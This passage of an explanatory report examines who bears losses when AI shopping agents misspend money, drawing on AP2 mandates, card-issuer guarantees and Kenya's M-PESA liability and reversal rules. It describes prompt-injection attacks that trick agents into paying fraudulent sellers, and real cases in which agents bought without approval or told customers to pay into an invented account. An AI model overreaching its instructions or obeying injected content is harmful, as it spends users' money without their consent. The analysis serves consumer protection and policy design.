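The design limits some obvious kinds of misuse. The agent must not use an open mandate for a second basket unless the merchant or payment company has rejected the first. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and a sample mandate in its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lasts one hour. The budget is in the payment mandate, which does not go to the airline's sales system, so the airline doesn't have to learn that the parent has $5,000 to spend.

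### What the signature proves

The signature shows that someone approved a particular set of conditions and that nobody has changed them since. The AI agent writes those conditions, so the signature does not prove that they match what the parent asked for. AP2 requires the agent to repeat the task back to the user, but does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants. If the agent writes down the wrong weekend and the parent approves without noticing, the signed mandate becomes evidence against the parent.

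It also matters whose key made the signature. AP2 allows either a credential belonging to the user or a key held by an AI company that the other parties trust. If the company's key is used, the signature shows that the company vouches for the user's approval. If the parent and the company later disagree about what the parent approved, the main evidence comes from the company itself.

Many instructions are also hard to express. For checkouts, the documentation defines conditions on permitted merchants and specific items, such as one pair of shoes in either red or blue. A rule such as "ask before buying anything nonrefundable" would need a new type of condition, with a data format and a method for software to check it.

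| Failure on the trip | What the mandates could prove | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: $400 to the lookalike car firm | Whether that firm was on the approved list | Whether the AI agent put the wrong firm on the list |
| Overreach: wrong weekend, $500 over budget | Whether the purchases broke the signed conditions | What the parent said, if the agent left it out |
| Misjudgment: hotel 40 minutes from the beach | The hotel, dates and price the agent accepted | Whether the hotel was a sensible choice |
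| Deception: fare without checked bags | The fare the airline signed | What persuaded the agent to accept it |
| Divided loyalty: overpriced insurance | The policy and its price | The commission, and whether it affected the choice |

Mandates are most useful against overreach, because software can compare a purchase with a signed limit and refuse it before any money moves. A $5,000 limit for the whole trip is harder to enforce, because the four purchases would be in separate baskets and someone would have to keep a running total. If the problem is misjudgment, a mandate could make the parent's position worse by proving that the hotel met every condition the parent had signed.

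AP2's documentation describes AP2 records as evidence that payment networks can use to settle accountability, but AP2 does not itself decide who pays. The documentation's scope excludes dispute procedures and how long companies must keep the records.

### When someone deceives the AI agent

A fraudster who can mislead the agent before it signs does not need to forge a signature. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested this possibility on the earlier version of AP2 and concluded that the protocol gives strong guarantees about what is executed but does not constrain how the agent makes its decisions. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and described attacks in which harmful instructions reach an agent through third-party content, such as a web page, instead of through the user's request.

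*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that signature verification still fails if someone tries to use a payment mandate for a different basket. But when an agent has chosen a fraudulent seller, the basket, the mandate and the payment can all match. The deceived agent is then much like the M-PESA customer who "returns" money to a scammer, since both have been tricked into making a payment with genuine credentials.

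Under Regulation E, how a fraud is carried out could determine who bears the loss. If a fraudster steals a token and spends it, the transfer is unauthorised. If the fraudster instead persuades the agent to buy from a fake shop, the user's own agent starts the payment, so the bank can argue that it was authorised. The user loses the same amount either way and may not know which happened.

### Records that different companies can match

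Mandates help only if companies use them. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the UCP shopping protocol, defines them as an optional extension that works only when both the merchant and the AI agent's platform support it. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, where a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing specifications for purchases by AI agents. EMVCo, which sets the technical standards for chip cards, is also working on a way for the companies involved in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

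Without shared records, a user's evidence can be accurate but prove very little. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Luitel imagines someone who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the AI company has the instruction not to buy, but none of these records connects the charge to the instruction.

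Luitel proposes that the AI company turn the user's request into limits, including "no purchase", that the user approves and other companies can check. A shop that required a mandate would then refuse the order. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would require many AI agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also have the government's standards institute identify or develop ways to verify an agent's authority. As Luitel notes, the bill would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the shop's order and the payment.

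## Who is liable for what the intermediary does

A record that links a charge to an instruction can prove a mistake, but it doesn't oblige anyone to refund the charge. Luitel's shopper, who told an AI agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, could prove what went wrong and still have to pay. M-PESA customers once had a similar problem with dishonest shops that served as cash agents, because Safaricom's contract denied any liability for those shops. Kenya changed this in 2014 by making providers liable for their cash agents. AI companies now use terms that resemble Safaricom's old ones.

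### Four reasons a company might have to pay

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for harm done by another who acts for it. If a delivery driver hits a parked car while working, the employer must usually pay for the repair, even if it chose the driver carefully and maintained the van well.

Suppose a clerk in an M-PESA shop pockets a 2,000-shilling deposit. Under vicarious liability, the customer only has to show that the clerk took the money while working for the provider. If liability depended on fault, she would need evidence that the provider itself was careless, for example by keeping the shop open after several similar complaints, and she would rarely have it.

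Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It applies to goods and sometimes software, but not to clerks. A voluntary guarantee is a company's promise to pay on conditions that the company writes and can usually change for future purchases.

Vicarious liability normally requires a person or company to have done something wrong. An AI agent is neither, so lawmakers would have to treat its error as that of the company behind it and define what counts as an error. They could ask whether a competent human assistant with the same instruction and information would have made the purchase. Under that test, booking a family's flights for the wrong weekend would be an error, but choosing a hotel 40 minutes from the beach may well not be.

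### What Kenya changed in 2014

M-PESA's old contract described the shops as independent contractors and excluded Safaricom's liability for their "acts or omissions" (Gibson, Lupo-Pasini and Buckley, 2015, *Regulating Digital Financial Services Agents in Developing Countries to Promote Financial Inclusion*). A customer who lost a deposit could claim only against the shop.

Kenya's Regulation 14(4) makes a provider liable to its customers for what its agents do "within the scope of the agency agreement". This agreement is the provider's contract with the shop that acts as its agent, and customers normally never see it. Regulation 14(5) bars the agreement from excluding the provider's liability. Regulation 14 does not mention exclusions in the customer's own contract, but Regulation 28(5), on payments made without the customer's knowledge, expressly allows contractual exclusions. This difference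 suggests that an exclusion of liability for agents in the customer's contract would fail.

The regulations also require providers to supervise the shops they are liable for. A provider must assess a shop's suitability, train its staff, supply a manual, and record the number and value of its transactions. It must also keep a register of shops it has suspended or dropped, with the reasons. The central bank can revoke the authorisation of a provider that manages its shops badly.

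Under this wording, a provider might argue that theft by a shop falls outside the "scope" of their agreement, because the contract authorises the shop to accept deposits, not to steal them. Gibson and colleagues think it is unclear whether the contract's terms alone determine that scope. Kenya's separate guideline for banks avoids the problem by making a bank responsible even for actions its contract did not authorise, as long as they relate to agent banking.

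It is also unclear who counts as an agent. The regulations define "agent" and "cash merchant" separately, and Regulation 14(4) mentions only agents, but M-PESA's old contract called the shops "cash merchants". Gibson and colleagues read the definition of "agent" as broad enough to include independent contractors, but still recommend that Kenya state this explicitly.

### Fiji, Malawi and a review of 22 countries

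Fiji's 2013 guideline makes banks liable for their cash agents "as agreed to in their contracts with Agents". That wording could mean that a bank is always liable and the contract settles the details, or that the contract can remove most of the liability. On the second reading, customers could lose their protection through a contract they had no part in.

In 2015, Malawi had no guideline on who was liable for what a mobile money shop did, and its draft e-money rules did not address the question. Courts would therefore have applied common law, under which a company is liable for what it authorised a shop to do and for what customers reasonably believed it had authorised. A customer could point to the company's name and colours on the shop, and the company could reply that it had given notice of the limits on the shop's authority, but few people would go to court over a $20 deposit.

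Kenya's approach is common elsewhere. *DFS Consumer Protection Regulations* (Aylward, Biscaye and colleagues, 2016), a University of Washington review of 22 developing countries, found that 16 made providers responsible for agent misconduct. Far fewer made them responsible for losses from system malfunctions (seven), fraud (three) or failed transfers (three). In South Africa, the provider and its agent are each liable for the whole loss, so the customer can claim from whichever is easier to reach.

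The review covered published rules in four languages, so it may have missed some. It also did not measure how often providers obeyed them.

### Whether customers actually got their money

There is very little published evidence on this. Gibson and colleagues "suspect" that Safaricom often covered losses from misconduct to protect its brand, but document no case. They describe such payments as discretionary under the old contract, so customers had no right to them. The man in Kibera whose deposit went missing got his cash back, but a technical failure had caused the problem, and the cash came from the shop's till.

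The Central Bank of Kenya probably has better evidence, because Regulation 29 requires providers to report complaints every month, along with the remedies they applied and the number of complaints still unresolved. If the central bank published those figures by type of complaint, researchers could compare how often customers lost money through a shop with how often the provider paid.

Safaricom also won most of its early customers before Regulation 14 existed. Gibson and colleagues, citing a 2013 article, put M-PESA's customers at over 17 million, so mobile money could grow without a legal duty on the provider to pay for its shops' misconduct. Customers may not have known about the exclusion, or may have expected Safaricom to help anyway. Since people may use a service without this duty, the case for it depends on whether it makes losses less common and distributes them more fairly.

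### The argument for making the provider pay

The argument has four premises:

1. The provider chooses, trains and monitors its cash agents.
2. Customers can do none of this.
3. The provider can spread a loss across millions of transactions, while a customer or shopkeeper may be ruined by it.
4. A loss should fall on a party that can both prevent it and afford it.

It follows that the provider should pay when a cash agent causes a loss.

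A rule that made only the shop liable would also run into what economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a shopkeeper owns 50,000 shillings and a careless clerk could cost customers 200,000. The shopkeeper can't lose more than 50,000, so they have no financial reason to guard against the other 150,000 in losses, which customers couldn't recover.

Gibson and colleagues worry that making only the shops liable would discourage shopkeepers from becoming cash agents. Providers might have to raise commissions to attract them, which could use up the savings from working through shops instead of branches. But if the provider pays for every loss and can't see what happens at the counter, a shop has less reason to take care and might overcharge customers or skip identity checks.

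They propose keeping the provider liable to customers and using its contract with the shop to reward good conduct and penalise bad conduct. The customer can then claim from a company that has money, and the shop still loses income when it behaves badly. Safaricom did something similar when it held back part of a shop's registration bounty.

These conclusions come from economic theory and a comparison of three legal systems, not from measurements of what happened after a rule changed. Aylward and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gutierrez and Singh that associated stronger consumer protection with less use of mobile banking among poorer people, possibly because providers passed the expense on to customers. The association does not prove that the rules reduced use, but protection could hurt poor customers if it made small transfers too expensive.

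### How well the argument fits AI companies

AI companies have more control over their agents than Safaricom had over its shops. Safaricom could not watch cash change hands in thousands of shops, but an AI company can record each step its agent takes and correct a fault for every user with one update. The concern about careless shopkeepers also mostly doesn't apply to AI agents, because software has no income of its own to protect. The company largely decides how carefully its agent checks a purchase, so if it were liable, it would be paying for the results of its own choices.

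Other businesses supply some of the tools an AI agent uses. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that OpenAI does not develop or verify third-party apps and that people use them at their own risk. Under Kenya's Regulation 23, which covers a similar situation, a provider that outsources an important part of its service keeps the same obligations to its customers. By analogy, an AI company would be responsible for a price-comparison tool it had built into its agent, even if another firm ran the tool. An app that the user found and added against the company's advice would be a harder case.

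Sellers also cause some losses by themselves. If the AI agent orders the right football boots and the shop sends the wrong ones, the AI company has done its job. The fare without checked bags is different, because reading a fare's terms is part of what the family asked the agent to do.

The premise that customers can't prevent the loss is weaker for AI agents. An M-PESA customer can't train a clerk, but a user writes the AI agent's instructions, sets its limits and may approve the final purchase. A mother who asks for football boots without mentioning that her son plays indoors has contributed to the mistake if the agent buys outdoor boots. Making the AI company pay for every disappointing purchase would be unfair, and people might take less care with their instructions.

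But users have little control over how the agent interprets a clear instruction. The parent who named the correct weekend had already taken the most obvious precaution. An approval screen gives the parent another chance to catch the error, but people often approve without reading, so the parent's failure to notice should not automatically excuse the company.

A large AI company can spread losses much as Safaricom can. A start-up could be in the same position as the shopkeeper with 50,000 shillings, so a rule for AI companies would need to require insurance or other financial backing.

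Copying the wording of Regulation 14(4) would also be a mistake. If an AI agent overreaches by going beyond its instructions, a company might argue that the agent acted outside the "scope" of its task and that the rule does not apply. The wording for Kenyan banks would work better because it covers unauthorised acts that relate to the service.

### A ten-cent precaution

Suppose an AI agent makes a costly error in one of every 1,000 purchases, and each error loses $300. The average loss is 30 cents per purchase:

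*expected loss = 1/1,000 × $300 = $0.30*

Now suppose the AI company can halve the error rate by having a second program compare each purchase with the original instruction, at a cost of 10 cents per purchase. The expected loss per purchase falls from 30 cents to 15, so the check is worth buying. Over a million purchases, it would cost $100,000 and prevent 500 errors, avoiding $150,000 in losses.

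Only the party that bears a loss has a direct financial reason to pay for preventing it. Suppose a check would cost an AI company $100,000 and prevent $150,000 in losses. If users bear those losses, the company pays for the check and users receive the benefit. If the company bears them, installing the check saves it a net $50,000.

In principle, users could solve this by paying the company for the check. They would gain from any price between 10 and 15 cents. The economist Ronald Coase argued that parties who could bargain at no cost would reach an efficient arrangement whoever was liable at the start. But one user can't negotiate with OpenAI over 12 cents, and most users don't know their agent's error rate.

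Making the company liable would probably add about 25 cents to the cost of each purchase, 10 for the check and 15 for the errors that remain. Users would pay this through fees or subscriptions, but it is less than the 30 cents they lose on average without the check. They would also exchange a small chance of losing $300 for a small, predictable charge.

The company does not have to bear the whole loss to have a reason to act. If it pays a share *s* of each loss, the check saves it *s* × 15 cents per purchase:

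*s × $0.15 > $0.10, so s > 2/3*

With these numbers, the company would have a reason to buy the check as long as users bore less than a third of each loss. If users bore 10%, or $30 of a $300 error, they would have some reason to write careful instructions, and the company would still save money by installing the check. The right split would differ for other errors and precautions, and some users could not easily afford even $30.

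### Who bears the loss under current terms

OpenAI's terms place the loss on users by making them responsible for what their dots do and for "transactions made on your behalf". Users must give the agent appropriate guidance, supervise it as closely as the task and its possible consequences warrant, monitor their accounts, and promptly raise any errors with their bank or payment provider.

The bank may then refuse to pay, as Wells Fargo's terms for AI agents allow. JPMorgan Chase goes further and blocks AI agents from shopping with credit card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Blocking agents prevents losses but also purchases that customers want.

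ChatGPT Wallet users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes with merchants. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives a defective item as an example and says merchants still handle returns and customer service. If the boots fall apart, the mother can complain to the shop and then dispute the charge. These protections are poorly suited to the family's flights, because the airline supplied the tickets the AI agent ordered.

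OpenAI's general terms also limit what it would owe if it were liable. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, an entry in a database of online terms, puts the limit at $100 or what the user paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. ConductAtlas found similar clauses on 287 of the 352 platforms it tracks. Some consumer laws may override such clauses.

A limit like this could remove the company's reason to buy the ten-cent check. If the company owed at most $100 for each $300 error, its expected cost would be 10 cents per purchase instead of 30. Halving the errors would then save it only 5 cents per purchase, less than the check costs. Users would still lose the other $200 on each error. A liability rule for AI agents would therefore need to stop companies from setting low limits in their contracts, as well as from excluding liability altogether.

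### Whether competition could do the same job

AI companies might reply that they don't need a liability rule because users will leave an AI agent that wastes their money. Safaricom apparently had a similar reason to protect its brand, and its early success shows that concern for reputation can matter a great deal.

The reply works best for errors that users notice and talk about. At one error per 1,000 purchases, someone who buys 100 things a year through an AI agent will see an error about every ten years, or every 20 years with a rival that has half the error rate. Shoppers couldn't tell the two companies apart from experience, so the safer one might pay for its checks without winning any customers.

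Competition can also reduce care. Kenya's competition authority opened Safaricom's shops to rival providers, and Safaricom responded by cutting its fees for small transactions by 67%. Gibson and colleagues feared that lower profits would make cash agents careless or drive them out of the business, and suggested a minimum fee. AI companies competing to offer the cheapest agent could have a similar reason to drop a check that users can't see.

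Companies can compete on guarantees more easily than on error rates, because shoppers can't measure an agent's reliability but can understand a promise to refund its mistakes. That promise would also be expensive for a company with an unreliable agent, so shoppers could treat it as some evidence of quality. American Express has provided the best test of this so far.

### American Express's guarantee

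In April 2026 American Express announced that it would protect cardholders against erroneous purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026; Payments Dive). The company called the commitment an industry first.

The company did not promise immediate cover. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* uses the words "in the future" and leaves the full terms for later. According to its outline, a claim would have to meet these conditions:

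- The customer has an eligible US credit card issued by American Express.
- The AI agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer tools.
- The agent has sent American Express a record of what the customer wanted, which the customer has authenticated.
- The purchase differs from that record.
- The customer has first tried to return the purchase, where possible.

American Express's protection would cover the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. The company may reject a claim if the customer's request was subjective, such as asking for the "best" product. It also reserves the right to change the terms.

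The outline suggests these results for the family trip, assuming the parent paid with an eligible card through a registered agent:

| Failure | Likely result | What it would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: $400 to the lookalike car firm | Covered | The record names the correct firm |
| Overreach: flights for the wrong weekend | Covered | The record includes the correct dates |
| Misjudgment: hotel 40 minutes from the beach | Not covered | The record sets no maximum distance |
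| Deception: fare without checked bags | Uncertain | Whether the record mentions the bags |
| Divided loyalty: overpriced insurance | Not covered | The policy matches the request |

This would be a real improvement for slips and overreach, because the parent could claim from the card issuer without having to prove that the AI company was careless. It is a more definite commitment than Safaricom's apparent habit of helping customers when it chose to.

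The protection also depends on which record American Express checks the purchase against. In ChatGPT Wallet, the user approves the finished basket. If American Express treats that approval as the authenticated record, flights for the wrong weekend would match it, and the parent might have no claim. The guarantee would then cover little more than changes made after approval. It would be much more useful if American Express checked the purchase against the parent's original instruction.

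American Express can't correct the AI agent itself, so it would have to put some pressure on the AI company to do so. It could refuse to register agents that make many errors or charge their companies for the refunds. Either would work much like the rewards and penalties in a cash agent's contract. The outline does not mention charging AI companies. If American Express paid the claims itself, the AI company would still have no direct reason to buy the ten-cent check.

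ChatGPT Wallet was the first product to use the American Express tools. Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reports that in December the companies began extending it to eligible subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. With more users, American Express's figures should eventually show how often it pays claims, if it publishes them.

### Why product liability would not pay for the flights

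The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases they can presume a defect. A company can't exclude this liability by contract.

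These rules would help users with some of their hardest problems, especially getting access to the AI company's records. But the directive compensates people for death, injury, property damage, and lost or corrupted data, not for purely financial loss. A user could have a claim if a defective AI agent ignored a recorded peanut allergy and ordered food that made them ill, but would have to rely on some other law if the defect made the agent book $3,000 flights for the wrong weekend.

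The limit exists because a software fault can cause small financial losses to a very large number of people, and manufacturers could face claims they had no way to predict. This reason is less convincing for an AI agent that spends money, because financial loss is the most obvious harm it can do and the company can cap the amount in advance.

### Making the party that could prevent the loss pay

Wagman suggests asking in advance which party can prevent a loss at the lowest cost. Lawyers and economists call that party the least-cost avoider. For the wrong weekend, it would probably be the AI company, which could compare the dates automatically. For the boots, it would be the mother, who could have added the word "indoor". For the missing bags, it might be the airline, which could have stated clearly what the fare left out.

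The card industry used this approach when it introduced chip cards. Whichever side had not adopted the technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards. A shop that kept its old card reader could have to pay for a fraud that a chip reader would have stopped. The rule gave shops a strong reason to upgrade without requiring anyone to prove carelessness in each case.

A similar rule could make an AI company pay whenever it had not kept a record of the user's instruction, or a merchant pay when it had not supplied refund terms that software could read. Wagman adds that companies can price and insure a risk more easily once they know who bears it.

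The approach is harder to apply when several parties contributed to a loss. If the parent first had to work out whether the AI company, the airline or the bank could have prevented the loss most cheaply, the dispute might cost more than the flights. The rule also sets out how companies should share losses among themselves, which is a separate question from whom the user should contact.

The user could instead claim from the AI company, which would then recover the money from any other business that was responsible. Suppose an AI company's users report 1,000 errors of $300 each. In 600 the agent misread a clear instruction, in 200 a merchant supplied false information, and in 200 the user's instruction was too vague. The company would refund $240,000 to users in the first two groups and reclaim $60,000 of it from the merchants. The users who gave vague instructions would bear their own $60,000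 in losses. All 1,000 users would know where to complain, but someone independent would need to decide which instructions were too vague.

Wagman doubts that companies will agree on such a system on their own. They all benefit from common standards for identity and payments, but each would prefer another company to bear the losses. Kenya's experience supports this doubt, since Safaricom's contract shielded it from liability until the government changed the rule.

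### Spending errors so far and who paid

Well-documented cases of AI agents misspending money are still rare. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and other charges, without asking him to approve the purchase. The charge went to Fowler's card. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed and could explain the agent's overreach. Under OpenAI's current terms for dots, the user would be responsible for a similar purchase.

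Anthropic bore the losses from its own AI agent's mistakes in a 2025 experiment called Project Vend. The company let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs, an AI testing company. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. The shop lost roughly $200. Because Anthropic bore the losses, it had a direct reason to find out why they happened.

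In the best-known case in which a customer won compensation, the chatbot gave advice but did not spend money. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

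The tribunal found Air Canada at fault for not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The ruling is most useful to customers who deal with a seller's AI agent, such as the one that sold pizzas for Papa Johns. If Moffatt's own AI agent had misread a correct page on the airline's site, Air Canada would have had a good defence, and Moffatt would have had to claim against the AI company.

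## Reversing a payment that went wrong

Jake Moffatt had to take Air Canada to a tribunal to recover the money its chatbot's mistake had cost him, and he won more than a year after he bought his tickets. Few people would do that over a $60 pair of boots, so most buyers depend on whatever procedure the shop or the payment company offers for reversing a purchase.

An M-PESA customer can ask for a payment back by forwarding a text message, but the recipient can usually refuse, and Safaricom cannot recover money that the recipient has already withdrawn. Many customers assume that the request will get their money back.

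### Five ways to undo a payment

The ways of getting a payment back differ in who has to agree and in what happens once the recipient has spent the money, though people use words such as "refund" and "reversal" loosely.

| Route | How it works | Who must agree | If the recipient has spent the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | The payer stops a payment before it completes | Nobody else | The recipient never had it |
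| Reversal | The payment provider returns a completed payment to the sender | On M-PESA, normally the recipient | The sender normally gets nothing |
| Refund | The seller pays the customer back | The seller, unless the law or its own terms oblige it to pay | The seller still owes any refund that is due |
| Chargeback | The card issuer takes the money back from the merchant's bank after the cardholder disputes the charge | The card issuer, under the network's rules | The merchant's bank pays, then tries to recover the money from the merchant |
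| Compensation | Someone responsible for the loss makes it good with their own money | Whoever is responsible, or a court | It makes no difference |

A chargeback is stronger than an M-PESA reversal mainly because the merchant's bank has to cover the refund if the merchant doesn't. If a fake shop takes $60 by card and empties its account the same evening, its bank still has to pay. When a stranger receives an M-PESA transfer by mistake and withdraws the money that evening, no one else has to repay the sender.

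### What Kenyan law lets a sender take back

Under Regulation 28(1) in the Kenya Gazette, a payer may not revoke a transfer once the payee's provider has received the instruction, unless the provider has "sufficient grounds" to reverse the payment under its own dispute procedure. The regulation does not define those grounds, so providers have a lot of discretion. When both people use M-PESA, Safaricom is the provider for both and receives the instruction as soon as the sender confirms it, so the sender's right to cancel ends within seconds.

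The rules are more generous when the provider makes the mistake. Under Regulation 28(4), a provider that is liable for a failed or defective transfer must restore the customer's account without undue delay and refund the charges. If a man enters his mother's number correctly and Safaricom's system credits a stranger, he should get back his 2,025 shillings and his 30-shilling fee. If he mistypes the number, Safaricom has carried out his instruction correctly and the rule doesn't help him. A bank could likewise say it carried out its instruction correctly when an AI agent names the wrong payee.

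Suppose he did mistype it, and notices straight away. Safaricom's *M-PESA Reversal* offers two phone apps, a WhatsApp chatbot and a text service for requesting a reversal. With the text service, the steps are:

1. He forwards the whole confirmation message to the number 456. People Daily's *M-Pesa transactions that are ineligible for reversal by Safaricom* gives him 24 hours to do this. After that he has to go through customer care, and he must report the mistake within a month.
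2. Safaricom's system checks that the request is valid and that the recipient still has enough money in the account.
3. He receives a text confirming that the reversal has started and promising an update within two hours.
4. Safaricom holds the money, and an automated call asks the recipient to accept or decline.
5. If the recipient accepts, Safaricom returns the money.

The two-hour promise covers only the update. When Safaricom introduced the automated call, Business Today's *Changes to M-Pesa Reversal Procedure Introduced* (2022) reported that both sides would argue their cases to the company after a refusal. People Daily's *Can you get your money back after a wrong M-Pesa transfer?* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Safaricom was telling senders to approach the recipient themselves or go to the police. The recipient generally has no right to keep a stranger's money, but proving that in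 court may cost more than 2,025 shillings.

Payments to businesses are harder to undo. Safaricom needs the merchant's cooperation to reverse a payment to a shop's till, and it treats online payments to companies such as Netflix and Amazon as final unless the customer has first taken the dispute to the merchant.

### Why shops and recipients need finality

Until June 2022 Safaricom completed reversals automatically, so the common belief that a sender can simply take back a payment was once close to the truth. This cost traders money, because a passenger could pay a minibus conductor by M-PESA, get off and take the fare back. Business Today reports that customers had swindled many businesses this way and that some traders had stopped accepting mobile money.

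One false reversal can cost a small trader the profit from many sales. Suppose she buys goods for 950 shillings and sells them for 1,000. If the customer takes the goods and reverses the payment, she loses 950 shillings and needs the profit from 19 honest sales to recover it.

Cash agents need finality even more. The mother in the village withdraws 2,000 shillings by sending e-money to the shop and taking the notes. If she could then reverse the transfer, the shop would lose 2,000 shillings of its float. The shopkeeper would have to refuse withdrawals or make her wait for her cash until the reversal period ended.

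Safaricom had protected some traders before the general change. Tech-ish (2026) describes Pochi la Biashara, a wallet Safaricom launched in October 2020 for market sellers and motorcycle taxi riders. From the start, customers could not reverse a payment to this wallet without the seller's approval.

Consent also protects people from a common scam. A fraudster sends a woman 1,000 shillings, then phones to say it was a mistake and asks her to send it back. She does, and he then asks Safaricom to reverse the original payment. If reversals were automatic, he would get 1,000 shillings back twice. Because the reversal needs her consent, she can refuse it. In another version, the fraudster sends only a fake text message and no money. The research organisation IPA's *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Tanzania 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) found that requests to "reverse"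 a payment were among the tricks fraudsters used most. An AI agent with access to its user's money could fall for the same story, so it should return a payment only through the provider's official procedure.

A working group at ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, tried to balance these risks. ITU's *Recommendations* advises regulators that if senders can check the recipient's name before paying, they should be able to reverse a transfer to another individual only with the recipient's consent. Without that check, senders might be able to revoke a transfer within a time limit, perhaps for a small fee. Payments to merchants should generally be final unless the merchant agrees to a reversal, because the sums are often larger and a customer could falsely claim to have paid the wrong number. The group still wanted customers to be able to dispute payments to fraudulent merchants.

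This reasoning gives some support to a cancellation period for payments made by AI agents. The case for making payments final is strongest when the sender has seen the recipient's name and pressed "Yes". When an AI agent pays while its user is asleep, no human has seen the name, so the user is in much the same position as an M-PESA customer before Hakikisha.

### How complaints end

Kenya's regulations also set deadlines for complaints. Under Regulation 39, a customer must complain to the provider within 15 days of the event. The provider must acknowledge the complaint, explain what it will do and when, and charge nothing for handling it. Regulation 40 gives the provider 30 days to resolve the complaint, and a customer who dislikes the decision can appeal to the central bank.

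These rules give the customer someone to complain to and a deadline for an answer, but a provider can resolve a complaint by refusing to pay. The 15 days also start at the event, even if the customer discovers the problem later. That is reasonable for a mistyped number, which the sender can see in the confirmation text, but it would work badly for the family's overpriced insurance, because the parent might not learn about the insurer's commission until months later.

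Customers also need to know that a reversal procedure exists. ITU's *Consumer Experience and Protection* found that only 6% of the provider contracts it reviewed specified whether and how customers could reverse a mistaken payment.

The best evidence on outcomes comes from Tanzania, where the limits are similar. The economist Francis Nyonzo explains in The Chanzo's *Why East Africa Needs True Mobile Money Reversibility* that a sender can correct a mistake only if the recipient has not yet withdrawn the money or passed it on. Mobile Money Africa's *TRANSACTION REVERSE APP LAUNCHED IN TANZANIA* describes how Tigo, a Tanzanian provider, made requests simpler by letting senders start a reversal themselves, after some had complained about long procedures at the call centre.

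Blackmon and colleagues interviewed 1,000 users of mobile money and similar services in Tanzanian markets. Of those who used payment services, 18% had sent money to a wrong number, even though 91% of respondents described an extra check before a first payment to a new number. The survey report's summary puts the share who could not recover the money at 71%, but a later page puts it at 29%. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone probably swapped "could" and "could not". The heading on the later page states that most people failed to recover the money, which supports the 71% figure but does not confirm it.

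The survey's wider results on complaints are more consistent. Only 35% of people who had lost money to fraud, unexpected fees or poor service in the past year tried to get the problem fixed. Among those who sought help over a loss, 38% recovered some or all of the money. If both rates apply to the same group, about 13% of people who lost money got any of it back by complaining. The average loss was about $15, so many may have decided complaining was not worth the trouble.

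Most people who complained got an answer within a day, and 75% were satisfied. About half of the complaints did not involve lost money, which helps explain why the satisfaction rate was so much higher than the recovery rate. Of the dissatisfied, 54% changed provider or cut back their use, compared with 19% of the satisfied. The sample was not representative of Tanzanian users, and people with worse problems may have been both less satisfied and more likely to leave.

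Nyonzo proposes a way to recover money from scammers who have already withdrawn it. The provider would give the scammer's account a negative balance, and the debt would carry over to any new SIM card registered under the scammer's national ID number. But a third of the people in the survey used a SIM card registered in someone else's name, so the wrong person could easily be charged.

### The race against withdrawal

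How quickly someone reports a mistake can matter more than how good the complaints procedure is. Suppose recipients withdraw half of the remaining mistaken funds every two hours. The share still in their accounts after *t* hours is:

*share left = (1/2)^(t/2)*

The table applies this to a $400 payment sent to the wrong car hire firm. As with M-PESA, the payment can be reversed only if the money is still in the firm's account.

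| Time before someone reports the mistake | Share left | Average amount left from $400 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 94% | $378 |
| 2 hours | 50% | $200 |
| 6 hours | 12.5% | $50 |
| 10 hours | 3% | $12.50 |

An M-PESA customer who reads the confirmation text at once is near the top of the table. If an AI agent pays at 10 p.m. and its user doesn't see the receipt until 8 a.m., that user is at the bottom, even if the receipt was perfect and arrived immediately.

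The two-hour figure is an assumption, and real recipients withdraw money at different speeds. Suppose half of the mistaken payments go to fraudsters, who withdraw half of what is left every ten minutes, and half go to ordinary people, who take a day to withdraw half. About 75% of the money would remain after ten minutes and 37% after ten hours. Almost everything left in the morning would be in ordinary people's accounts, so the user with the 10 p.m. payment would have a fair chance of undoing an honest mix-up but almost no chance of recovering money from a fraudster.

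A program that checks each of an AI agent's purchases against the user's original instruction could alert the payment provider to a mistake within minutes, even while the user is asleep. The provider would still have to act on the alert, and recent Kenyan court cases suggest what that could involve.

### Freezing the money during a dispute

In February 2023, Sammy Kamonjo Kiburi, an advocate in Nakuru, sent 2,050 shillings (about $16) through M-PESA to the wrong account at KCB, a Kenyan bank. He reported the mistake within minutes, but KCB did not act before the account holder withdrew the money. Money254's *Court Makes Landmark Ruling on Recovery of Mobile Money Mistakenly Sent* reports that the High Court upheld a finding that KCB was negligent. The judge also held that the bank should have told Kiburi who had received the money.

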